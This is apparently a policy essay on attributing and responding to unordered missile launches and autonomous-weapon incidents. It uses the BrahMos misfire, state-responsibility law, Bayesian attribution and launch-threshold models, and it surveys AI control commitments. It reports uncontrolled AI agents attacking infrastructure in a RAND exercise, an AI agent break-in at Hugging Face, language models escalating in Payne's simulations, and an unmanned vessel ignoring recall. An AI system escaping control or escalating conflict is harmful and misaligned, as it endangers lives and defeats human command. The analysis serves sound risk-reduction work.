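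After five and a half months, the Indian government stopped blaming the machine and blamed its crew instead. DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022) reports that on 23 August the Indian Air Force dismissed three officers, after an inquiry found that their departures from standard procedure had caused the launch. One was a commanding officer of the BrahMos unit, according to ThePrint's *3 IAF officers sacked for accidental firing of BrahMos missile* (2022). Under both explanations, nobody in authority had ordered the strike, but changing an explanation gives sceptics more reason to doubt it. Pakistan rejected India's "purported closure" of the case and asked for a joint investigation, as Scroll.in's *Accidental firing of missile into Pakistan caused loss of Rs 24 crore* reports. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani think tank, still considered the Indian explanation unsatisfactory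 after details of the inquiry had come out in court.

Those details emerged because one of the dismissed officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, sued. The Air Force told the Delhi High Court that the crew knew the combat missiles' connectors were still attached and failed to stop the launcher's commander from firing. Sharma replied that the written procedure did not make clear who had to disconnect them after a check, and that the commanding officer had bypassed him by telling the operations officer directly about a change to the mission (The Week, *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan*, 2024). Sharma had argued earlier that he was trained only in maintenance (The Wire, 2023).

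These are competing claims in a lawsuit, and each side had reason to shift the blame, but both describe a failure that a clear command line is meant to prevent. The Air Force says people saw a hazard and did not intervene. Sharma says they did not know whose job it was to do so, and that news of a change of plan did not reach one of the officers concerned.

The crew could do nothing about the missile once it had launched, so telling Pakistan was the only safety measure left. *Flying Under The Radar*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that BrahMos appears to have no self-destruct mechanism, unlike India's nuclear-armed missiles. A government lawyer told the Delhi High Court in March 2023 that the accident could have led to war. The court's order of 11 March 2024, two years after India's admission, shows that Sharma had still not filed his reply.

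### What the law decides

Under international law, India could not have escaped responsibility by blaming the three officers. The main rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts and governments accept most of them as customary law, which binds states even though the articles are not a treaty.

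Article 4 treats the conduct of any state organ as the state's own act. An organ is a person or body through which the state acts, whether a private or a general. Article 7 extends this to organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions, if they act in an official capacity. In Caire, the leading case, two Mexican officers failed to extort money from a French national, took him to a barracks and shot him. The commission that heard the claim held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their status as officers and used means available to them because of it.

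Lawyers and intelligence analysts use "attribution" differently. A lawyer can attribute a launch to a state that tried to prevent it, while an analyst can conclude that the state's leaders didn't want it. A president who is told "we have attributed the attack" should ask which kind of attribution the speaker means.

The Articles do not mention autonomous machines, so applying them to a rogue weapon takes some argument. A drone is equipment, not a state organ that can disobey orders. But the people who armed it, sent it out and supervised it are state organs, so their conduct is attributable to the state. One could also compare the drone to a soldier who exceeds orders, since the state chose and armed both. Otherwise a government could reduce its responsibility by replacing soldiers with software, which would be a strange result.

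 A state facing a large claim could resist that comparison by arguing that Article 7 covers disobedient people and that nobody here disobeyed.

Such a state might also plead force majeure under Article 23, which excuses a breach caused by an unforeseen event beyond the state's control. The plea fails if the state's conduct contributed to the event or the state had accepted the risk. A government that had ignored earlier reports of the same fault would have trouble showing that neither was true.

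Responsibility is harder still to assign when a weapon has been compromised. The intruder's conduct is not the owner's, and if another state instructed, directed or controlled the intruder, Article 8 makes the attack that state's act. The Articles also transfer responsibility when one state lends an organ to another, but that rule requires consent, so it does not cover a hijacked weapon. The owner might still have to answer for its own failures, such as leaving the weapon in service after learning of the intrusion. An early report from the watch helps to show that the government did not order the attack, but it also establishes when the government knew of the intrusion and should have acted.

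Responsibility in this sense mostly determines who must stop, apologise and pay. It does not give a state the right to counter-attack. That right depends on the separate rules on self-defence, which require an armed attack and a necessary and proportionate response. Lawyers disagree about whether an accident can be an armed attack. In a 2003 case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice asked whether the attackers had specifically aimed at American ships, which suggests that intention matters.

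Responsibility also does not make retaliation wise. India was responsible for the BrahMos from the moment it crossed the border, but nobody in New Delhi had decided to launch it, so a Pakistani missile in return could not have deterred that decision and might well have prompted India to launch deliberately.

### When a third party wants the war

Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a conflict that a third party provokes between two nuclear-armed states. The third party has to make one state believe that the other has attacked, and that state has to retaliate before it discovers the mistake.

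Many strategists thought it unworkable for a small state to start a nuclear war by imitating a Soviet attack, because the state would need its own missile and a launch site that did not reveal who had fired it. Johnson (2021) argues in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that digital technology has made the idea more plausible, because deliberate provocation is becoming easier than acquiring a nuclear weapon. In a review of his later book, the Arms Control Association describes the possible culprits as non-nuclear states or non-state groups that use AI.

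In a 2016 example given by the Modern War Institute at West Point, a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too, and Israel's defence ministry then dismissed the report as fictitious. The episode shows that a crude fake can reach a minister and get a public reply. It is weak evidence that one could start a war, since a tweet is a far smaller step than an attack and the minister apparently had no warning from any sensor.

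A false launch report would have to survive a check against satellites and radars, but an intruder who gained control of a real weapon could launch an actual missile. The missile would come from the suspected state's territory and forces, so good technical evidence would point strongly to the wrong culprit. Only that state's own records could show that someone else was in control, and it might need days to find traces of the intruder in them.

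### RAND's exercise with an unknown attacker

The American research organisation RAND tested how officials might respond when they can't tell whether they face a foreign attack or an AI system that nobody controls. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. Players took the parts of the senior officials who advise the President on national security.

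The session began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were under way abroad. Nobody knew who was responsible, but the players had to recommend a response. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through the world's networks. The agents' motive was unknown.

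The players' plans depended heavily on whom they suspected, and the plans were incompatible. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to move forces to pre-empt it elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they needed China's rapid help to lock down networks, which would be hard to ask for after mobilising against it.

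The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating suspect data centres, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. They wanted better ways to trace an AI agent to its owner and to tell an accident from an attack. Fear of further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive options, which is worrying because that fear will be greatest when the attacker is still unknown.

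The exercise can't show how often real officials would make the wrong choice. About 50 people took part, roughly two-thirds of them analysts rather than current or former officials, and RAND had no comparison group. Participants also got a clear answer after a week, and the scenario involved no nuclear strike.

A week was a fair guess, though, since OpenAI needed about that long to link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Hugging Face could report the attack, but it took OpenAI's records to establish whose agents were responsible. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, which describes a tabletop exercise the think tank held on 21 July with members of two House committees, treats the break-in as a sign of things to come.

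### An illustration with numbers

Analysts can combine such clues using Bayes' rule. They start with a probability for each explanation, multiply it by the chance of seeing the new evidence if that explanation were true, and scale the results to add up to 100 per cent.

Suppose a nuclear-armed state detects a launch from its rival's territory. Before counting the missiles, its analysts estimate a 90 per cent chance that the rival ordered the attack, a 7 per cent chance that the rival's own people or machines launched without orders, and a 3 per cent chance that a third party is in control. These and all later numbers are invented for illustration.

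The analysts then see that only one missile is coming. They estimate that 2 per cent of attacks ordered by a government would involve just one missile, compared with 70 per cent of accidents and 60 per cent of attacks by a third party.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of a single missile | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered attack | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 21% |
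| Unordered launch | 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.049 | 58% |
| Third party | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.018 | 21% |

The products add up to 0.085, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. An ordered attack was by far the most likely explanation at the start, but a lone missile is 35 times as probable in an accident as in an ordered attack, which outweighs the difference in the starting probabilities.

The rival then calls to say it did not order the launch. A guilty government would probably deny it too, so the analysts put the chance of a denial at 80 per cent if the attack was ordered and 90 per cent in the other two cases. Because these figures are so close, the call barely changes their estimate of how likely each case is.

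Now suppose the rival backs its denial with evidence of lost control that the analysts can check, such as a fault report from before the launch that their own intercepts confirm. The analysts estimate that a government could produce such evidence 5 per cent of the time if it had ordered the attack, 60 per cent if the launch was unordered, and 50 per cent if a third party had intruded.

| Explanation | After the single missile | With a bare denial | With checkable evidence instead |
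|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered attack | 21% | 19% | 2% |
| Unordered launch | 58% | 59% | 75% |
| Third party | 21% | 22% | 23% |

The evidence matters because it is hard to fake. If a guilty government could forge it half the time, the chance of an ordered attack would fall only to 19 per cent, no better than after a bare denial. Analysts should therefore spend their few minutes working out how the rival could have forged the evidence, rather than judging how sincere the caller sounds.

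The starting figures also matter a great deal. This table varies the initial chance of an ordered attack and keeps the other two explanations in the same seven-to-three ratio.

| Initial chance of an ordered attack | After the single missile | With a bare denial | With checkable evidence instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, in a calm month | 3% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 90%, as above | 21% | 19% | 2% |
| 99%, during a war | 75% | 72% | 20% |

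The BrahMos landed in a fairly calm month. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days, and the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) describes "unprecedented levels of mis- and disinformation" during the conflict. A stray missile during that fighting would have looked much more like a deliberate one, and Pakistani officers would have had more reason to doubt any Indian explanation.

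The missile's target can change the result as much as the political situation can. If the lone missile were heading for the capital, the analysts might think that 20 per cent of ordered attacks would look like this, rather than 2 per cent. With the original starting figures, the chance of an ordered attack would then be 73 per cent after the first step, and still 19 per cent after they included the checkable evidence.

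Multiplying the figures also assumes that the clues are independent. A government that planned a single, deniable strike would prepare false records beforehand, so the lone missile and the convincing evidence would appear together, and the calculation would make the government look more innocent than it was.

The third party's share stays between 21 and 23 per cent in the main example. Even with proof that the rival lost control, analysts would still know little about whether a fault or an intruder was responsible. To tell which, they would need traces of the intrusion itself, and until somebody finds them, neither government can be sure that the intruder won't fire again.

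## Deciding whether to retaliate when responsibility is uncertain

A president told there is a 21 per cent chance that a rival ordered an attack still has to decide whether to retaliate. The right choice depends on how much harm would come from retaliating if the rival did not order the attack, how much would come from holding back if it did, and what the country would lose by waiting for a better estimate.

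### Four options

| Option | What the President needs to know about the rival's command | Which US forces remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Launch under attack | That the rival's leaders ordered the attack, with only minutes to find out | Whatever he holds back and the attack misses |
| Absorb the strike, then respond | The same, but with hours or days to find out | Submarines at sea, bombers that took off in time, and silos that the attack missed |
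| Respond in a limited way | Who fired, and whether the rival's leaders still control their other forces | Most of the force, if the attack was small |
| Wait before deciding whether to respond | Nothing yet | The same forces as after absorbing the strike |

Launching under attack cannot stop missiles already in flight, so it can save American lives only if it destroys weapons the rival has not yet fired. Its main purpose is to use the 400 or so US land-based missiles before an attack destroys them in their silos, whose positions are well known.

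The rest of the force is harder to hit. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2025 that submarine missiles carried about 970 of roughly 1,770 deployed US warheads, and silo missiles carried about 400. Submarines in port are vulnerable, but a rival who destroyed every silo would still face the submarines at sea. The Pentagon said in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that it could launch under attack but did not rely on doing so.

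A limited response, such as a conventional strike on the base that fired, makes sense only if someone on the other side can understand it and stop the attack. If the missile came from a unit that had lost contact with its capital, destroying that unit might prevent a second launch, but bombing the capital would punish the only people able to regain control. If an intruder fired the missile, even a small strike would hit a country that was also the intruder's victim.

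Waiting leaves open whether to respond at all, while a president who absorbs a strike may already have decided to respond later. Waiting therefore suits a small attack of unknown origin. In the meantime, the president can still move bombers and ships to safer positions, though the rival may see this as preparation to strike.

### How sure is sure enough

A simple model shows how confident the President should be before he launches under attack. Let *p* be the probability that the rival's leaders ordered the attack. If they did, let *L* be the value of the weapons and command posts he loses by not firing in time. If they did not, let *W* be the harm from launching, including the people his missiles kill and the retaliation that follows.

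The expected cost of waiting is *pL*, and the expected cost of launching is (1 − *p*)*W*. Launching is better only if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *W*/(*W* + *L*)

An operator should stop a suspect drone on fairly weak evidence because a needless stop usually does little harm. Similar arithmetic gives a very high threshold for a nuclear launch because a needless one does enormous harm. The next table uses illustrative situations and sets *W* at 100. The units are arbitrary because only the ratio between *W* and *L* matters.

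| *L* | Launch only above | A situation that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | One or two incoming missiles, with submarines safe at sea |
| 5 | 95% | A large attack on the silos, with submarines safe at sea |
| 20 | 83% | A large attack, with few submarines at sea or some of them in danger |
| 100 | 50% | An attack that could destroy the country's whole nuclear force |

Submarines raise the threshold because they reduce what the President loses by waiting. If the rival's navy started hunting them during a crisis, *L* might rise from 5 to 20. A president who was 90 per cent sure that the rival had ordered the attack should wait if *L* is 5 but launch if it is 20, even though his evidence about the attack is the same. Each side therefore has a selfish reason not to hunt the other's submarines.

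The threshold applies to the probability that the rival's leaders ordered the attack, which is a stricter test than whether a missile is really in the air. In the earlier example of a lone missile, that probability was 75 per cent even during a war, which is too low to justify a launch if *L* is 20 or less. A lone missile also can't destroy hundreds of silos, so *L* would probably be close to 1 and the threshold close to 99 per cent. A missile aimed at the capital is an exception, because it could kill the people who give launch orders. How much that adds to *L* depends on whether somebody else can lawfully and reliably take over.

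The model leaves out deterrence. It treats *p* as fixed, but a rival's decision to attack depends partly on the response it expects. If the rival's leaders were certain that the President would never launch under attack, they might be more tempted to strike the silos. The temptation is small as long as submarines can retaliate the next day. It is much greater against a country that keeps its few weapons at known bases, and such a country may deliberately leave its rivals unsure whether it would wait before retaliating.

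The model also includes only two choices, which leaves out a limited conventional strike. If such a strike, made by mistake, cost 10 instead of 100, and *L* were 5, the threshold would fall to 67 per cent. This figure overstates the case for a limited strike, because such a strike would seldom save as many weapons as a full launch, and the rival might not recognise it as limited.

Errors in *p* worry me most? No single number can show how reliable it is.

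Suppose analysts report a 95 per cent chance that an attack is real, but when they report that figure, the attack is real only 80 per cent of the time. If *L* is 20, the reported figure gives an expected loss of 5 for launching and 19 for waiting, so launching looks far better. The true figure gives 20 for launching and 16 for waiting, so waiting is better. Nobody can measure this overconfidence in advance, because every publicly known warning of a mass nuclear attack has been false.

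The President can also wait for more information. A five-minute delay does little harm if he can still launch afterward, and data from a second radar may arrive in that time.

### Whether "the machine did it" should excuse a launch

With autonomous weapons, governments will more often be able to say that nobody ordered an attack. In *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026), the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto warns that governments will have to track how complex systems behave as well as interpret other nations' intentions.

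If rivals always accepted a malfunction as an excuse, a state could fire a missile at a port, blame the software and keep whatever advantage it gained. It would also have less reason to pay for testing and supervision, since it would not be held responsible for weapons it controlled poorly.

If rivals never accepted that a launch was accidental, an accident like India's 2022 firing of a BrahMos missile into Pakistan could start a war. The minutes after an accident would also become more dangerous. If an autonomous system had fired one nuclear missile and its country's leaders were certain of massive retaliation, they would have a reason to fire the rest before losing them.

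The United States accepted a similar excuse in 1987. On 17 May an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Iraq said the pilot had mistaken the ship for an Iranian one. It apologised and later paid compensation, but never let American investigators question the pilot. The United States did not retaliate. It was leaning towards Iraq in the war against Iran, which made the explanation easier to accept, and it would probably have been less patient with Iran.

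A government can refuse to excuse a launch and still decide not to retaliate. It can demand compensation, an inspection and the withdrawal of every weapon of the same type. Those demands would remove most of what a state could gain by faking an accident, without turning a real accident into a war. They would also help test whether the launch was an accident, because a state that had attacked on purpose would be reluctant to withdraw weapons it planned to use next. But if the missile had destroyed a city, few presidents could settle for compensation, however good the evidence of an accident.

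The excuse should also count for less each time a state uses it, because a state that keeps a weapon in service after two unexplained launches has chosen to accept the risk of a third.

Some states may want their rivals to fear an accident. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which one side deliberately raises a danger that neither side fully controls. Switching weapons to autonomous mode during a crisis can be such a threat. If a government did this to frighten a rival and the weapons then attacked, it could hardly claim that the attack was a surprise.

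### When the defender's command is unclear

Applying the threshold requires someone with authority to weigh the costs, but an attack may kill that person or cut communications with the people who carry out orders. If the President dies or cannot serve, US law passes the powers of the office to the Vice President, then the Speaker of the House, then the president pro tempore of the Senate, and then the cabinet, beginning with the Secretary of State.

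On 30 March 1981, while surgeons operated on President Reagan after a shooting and Vice President Bush was flying back from Texas, Secretary of State Alexander Haig misstated the order of presidential succession. He told reporters "I am in control here" and placed himself next after Bush. He also told them that US forces were not on a higher alert. Tapes that Richard Allen, the national security adviser, recorded in the White House Situation Room show that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had moved some bomber crews to greater readiness. A Soviet analyst who compared Haig's words with activity at the bomber bases could have concluded that Washington was lying.

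The 9/11 Commission found that on 11 September 2001 Vice President Cheney passed on authority to shoot down hijacked airliners and believed that fighter pilots had received it. NORAD's commanders had not passed it to the pilots over Washington and New York. Meanwhile, other fighters took off from Andrews Air Force Base at the Secret Service's request. Their pilots did have permission to fire, but they had received it outside the military chain of command, without NORAD's knowledge.

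### Predelegation

One answer to these failures is to give subordinates authority in advance. On 22 May 1957 President Eisenhower approved a basic authorisation for commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency, and detailed instructions followed in 1959. The instructions allowed certain senior commanders to retaliate against a nuclear attack if there was no time to get a decision from the President or a successor. The documents stayed secret for about four decades.

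Predelegation makes it less attractive to attack the capital first, because killing the President would not prevent retaliation. But it transfers the decision to commanders when information is worst. A commander may be unable to reach the White House because of an attack or because a telephone line is broken. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a commander who faced a large Soviet military action and could not reach the President might start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

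Notes of an October 1968 White House meeting, which the National Security Archive published in 2012, describe orders code-named Furtherance that called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if an attack had killed the President or he could not be found, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Commanders following these orders could have struck a country that had not attacked, because they did not need to know who was responsible or whether the attack was deliberate. President Johnson approved changes that allowed a response against either country alone and ended the nuclear response to a conventional attack.

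No public document shows a predelegation in force today.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union responded to the same fear by building a communications system called Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". The evidence that the system existed is much stronger than the evidence for the popular claim that a computer would destroy the United States by itself.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
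| The Soviet Union built rockets that could broadcast launch orders in flight if ordinary communications failed | Strong. People who worked on the system have described it in detail. |
| The military tested it in November 1984 and put it into service in 1985 | Good, but mostly from the same former insiders. |
| A small crew in a bunker would send the order if leaders had activated the system, contact with them was lost and sensors detected nuclear explosions | Fairly good. It rests largely on Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who worked on Soviet nuclear communications. |
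| The system could launch everything with no human involved | Weak. In David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), designers considered a fully automatic version but did not build it. |
| Russia still operates it | The commander of Russia's missile forces said so in 2011. Outsiders can't confirm how it works now. |

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. A Soviet leader with an ambiguous warning could activate it and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. In the model's terms, Perimeter reduced *L* and so raised the threshold. The argument is sound but leaves out the bunker crew, who would still have had to act with almost no evidence about who was responsible. Sensors that detect an explosion can't show who caused it, and the leaders who might have known would be dead or out of reach.

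Moscow kept the Dead Hand secret during the Cold War, so it could not have deterred anyone who was unaware of it. Russian politicians have since discussed it more openly. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, alluded to it in an online quarrel with President Trump, who announced the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

### What players do in wargames

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) is the usual starting point for research on autonomous weapons and escalation. Its wargame set China against the United States and its Asian allies in a future conventional crisis where both sides had advanced autonomous systems. To show resolve, players changed how much autonomy they gave their weapons. The weapons' speed then led to escalation they had not intended. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse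 than people at reading signals, especially those meant to de-escalate.

This was a single exploratory game, so it shows how such an accident could happen but not how often. Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) compared groups facing different versions of a crisis and found that players retaliated less after losing a drone than after losing an aircraft with people aboard. Unmanned weapons can therefore reduce the pressure to escalate when they are the ones lost, but that restraint may not extend to cases where a drone kills people.

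Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a much larger game with 580 players, published in 2023 as *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. They varied whether teams had a cyber weapon that worked against the rival's nuclear command system, and whether their own system was vulnerable. Teams that feared for their own system did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, but vulnerability encouraged some to hand authority to subordinates or to automate, the remedies Eisenhower and the Soviet designers had chosen. Teams with a cyber weapon were more worrying, because overconfidence in it encouraged them to attack the rival's nuclear forces.

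RAND's 2025 Robot Insurgency exercise had human players respond to an unknown attacker. Kenneth Payne's 2026 study used language models as the players instead. New Scientist reported that 86 per cent of his simulated conflicts included accidents, in which an action escalated further than the model had intended. It also reported that no model ever surrendered or gave way completely. The models' choices are poor evidence of what real leaders would do. A more useful study would present human teams with one unexplained launch and vary the quality of the evidence that nobody had ordered it.

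### What governments have promised

Governments have made several promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is political and has no means of verification. Its wording covers only the decision, not the warning that prompts it or the plans the President chooses from.

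A month later, Congress made it US policy, in section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA, that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. These include the checks on messages from command authorities and the principle that people must act to carry out the President's decision. The policy applies further down the chain of command than the US–China statement, but it carries no penalty for violations and does not mention early warning.

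The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 1 December 2025) is broader. In it the Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution does not define "human control and oversight", and Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

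Mexico proposed the text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as six nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel) and Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained (RSIS, 2026), so none voted in favour.

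Those votes do not show that the nuclear powers want machines to decide. The resolution takes note of a French and British policy of keeping humans involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which is wider than the US–China statement because it covers the information behind a decision. France and Britain still voted against the resolution. India, after abstaining, told the Assembly in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes an American objection to creating a "global governance regime", but this explained the US vote on a separate resolution about military AI in general.

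In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went beyond a statement of policy and approved a draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA that would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft was still not law in mid-November. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. That bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would ban this use "except as may be provided in another statute", so a later Congress could make exceptions.

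| Commitment | What it covers | Force | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political | Warning, targeting, and carrying out an order |
| Fiscal 2025 NDAA | Nuclear safeguards, including human action to carry out the President's decision | US policy | Warning and advice to the President |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Not binding | How much control is enough |
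| Senate committee draft, 2026 | The decision to start a launch or detonation | None unless enacted | Warning and targeting |

Suppose one AI program reports an attack, a second recommends targets, and the President approves the recommendation two minutes later. A human has made the decision, as the US–China statement and the Senate draft require, but nearly all his information came from machines. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, made a similar point in October 2026 when he said that AI was spreading into early warning and intelligence gathering, and that it was hard to tell at what point people lost control, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026).

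On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons warned about AI in "early warning systems" and in command and control, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed countries stayed away from the conference.

Senator Gillibrand's Senate bill, S. 4656, would close part of the gap in American law. Section 6 would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to select nuclear targets or carry out a launch. The bill would regulate warning systems less strictly. Its definition of "high-consequence" AI mentions nuclear command, control and communications, but its list of categories that the Secretary must designate does not. A program that filtered missile warnings would need a senior official's approval before deployment only if the Secretary chose to designate it or judged that it fell within a general category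 for AI whose failure could cause deaths or a major mission failure.

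## Telling the other government

A president deciding whether to retaliate may not know that the other government has lost control of a weapon, and only that government can provide this information. Its officials must decide whether to admit the loss of control to the country at risk, and how quickly. Cold War agreements require them to disclose it in some cases.

### The duties in force

The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1971, creates the most direct duty to tell the other government. Article 2 requires each side to notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The weapon's owner must also make every effort to render it harmless or destroy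 it. Because the article covers unexplained incidents, a government can't wait to learn whether a fault or an intruder was responsible before it notifies the other side.

Article 3 requires the same immediate notice when warning systems detect unidentified objects, or when there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications, if either event could create a risk of war between the two countries. A break-in at a satellite ground station could therefore require notice before any weapon had moved.

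Neither article clearly covers Vessel Four, the unmanned vessel that ignored a Marine lieutenant's recall, because its gun is conventional. The *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War (1973)*, reproduced by Alpha History, comes closer. It requires urgent consultations when relations between the two countries, or between either of them and a third, "appear to involve the risk of a nuclear conflict". If Vessel Four were heading for a Chinese submarine base during a crisis, Washington might have to consult Moscow, but the agreement would not require it to call Beijing.

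Under the U.S. Department of State's 1988 *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area before launching any long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile. For a submarine, the launch area can be as vague as one quadrant of an ocean. The Russian analyst Igor Korotchenko explains in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026) that such notices let warning crews know that the missile they are tracking is a test. An accidental launch would also stand out because nobody would have announced it.

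| Agreement | What it requires | Evidence that it still operates |
|---|---|---|
| 1971, accidents | Immediate notice of certain nuclear incidents | No end date, and neither side has announced its withdrawal |
| 1973, prevention of nuclear war | Urgent consultations | The same |
| 1987, risk reduction centres | A direct link between the two capitals for notices | Russia used the link in November 2024 |
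| 1988, launches | 24 hours' notice of planned launches | Russian officials confirmed it twice in 2026 |

New START, the last treaty limiting the two arsenals, expired in February 2026, but these agreements do not depend on it. A month later Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the launch agreement was working, according to RIA Novosti's *Соглашение с США об уведомлениях о пусках ракет работает, заявил Рябков* (2026). His ministry said in August that Russia still sent the notices on a reciprocal basis, as RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026) reports. The best evidence that the link works is from 21 November 2024, when Russia warned the United States through the risk reduction centres before firing its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine. The Kremlin said the warning came 30 minutes ahead, and the Pentagon confirmed receiving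 brief notice.

The duties of 1971 and 1973 are harder to test, because governments need them only in emergencies and seldom publish what they send.

China has a launch-notification agreement with Russia but not with the United States. In July 2026 it gave several Pacific countries only hours' notice of a submarine missile test, according to Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests*. The next month 41 states called for at least 24 hours' notice, and China's disarmament ambassador rejected their statement, as Gokce (2026) reports in *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches*.

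### Who may send the notice

The 1971 agreement makes the hotline the main route for urgent messages. Washington and Moscow set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. It began as a teleprinter link and is reserved for heads of government, according to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*.

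The centres opened in 1988, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet (now Russian) one in the defence ministry in Moscow. They mostly exchange routine treaty notices and have no role in managing crises. Each government controls its own centre, and either may also send extra messages through them as a gesture of good will. Officials could therefore use the centres to send a notice about Vessel Four, even though no agreement requires one.

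The lieutenant can't send the message herself, because she doesn't know whether another headquarters gave the vessel new orders. If she told a foreign navy that none had, and another command then admitted changing the mission, the United States would have made a false statement about an armed vessel near another country's coast. The foreign officer would also have little reason to rely on her, because under international law a president's or foreign minister's statements can bind the state, but a lieutenant's can't.

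She can still broadcast a safety warning if her orders allow it. She could say "Armed vessel not under control, keep clear," which reports what she has seen without claiming anything about American intentions. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which the American, Chinese and Russian navies accepted in 2014, gives ships' captains standard signals for communicating with each other. A captain near Vessel Four might reach a foreign patrol boat well before Washington reached the boat's government.

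### From Washington to the other coast

If the report is relayed promptly, officials in Washington learn about Vessel Four at 02:25, 19 minutes before the vessel enters foreign waters at 02:44. The times for the remaining steps are invented.

| Step | Minutes | Prompt relay | After a 20-minute delay at company level |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Military Command Center hears | | 02:25 | 02:45 |
| Staff ask each headquarters whether it retasked the vessel | 5 | 02:30 | 02:50 |
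| Senior officials agree on the wording | 6 | 02:36 | 02:56 |
| The message reaches the other capital | 1 | 02:37 | 02:57 |
| Officials there translate it and alert their coastal forces | 5 | 02:42 | 03:02 |

The prompt notice arrives two minutes before the vessel crosses the line, and the delayed one arrives 18 minutes after, when the vessel is six nautical miles inside it. The table includes translation because, under the 1987 agreement, each centre writes in its own language.

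A missile leaves less time for a warning. If a crew took five minutes to report an unauthorised launch and the other steps took the same 17 minutes, the warning would reach the other side's forces 22 minutes after launch. A missile from a distant silo would land eight minutes later, while one from a nearby submarine would have landed seven minutes earlier. Even with the silo launch, the other president might have had to decide how to respond before hearing the warning.

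Sending the notice in two parts would save most of this time. At 02:25 the command center could send a message that senior officials had approved months earlier: "We have lost control of an armed unmanned vessel at this position. We are finding out why." It would reach the coastal forces at 02:31, 13 minutes before the crossing. This first message must not claim that nobody ordered the movement, because nobody will have checked yet. The President would have to delegate the power to send it, and a duty officer might occasionally send one by mistake, which would be embarrassing but easy to correct.

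### What makes a notice believable

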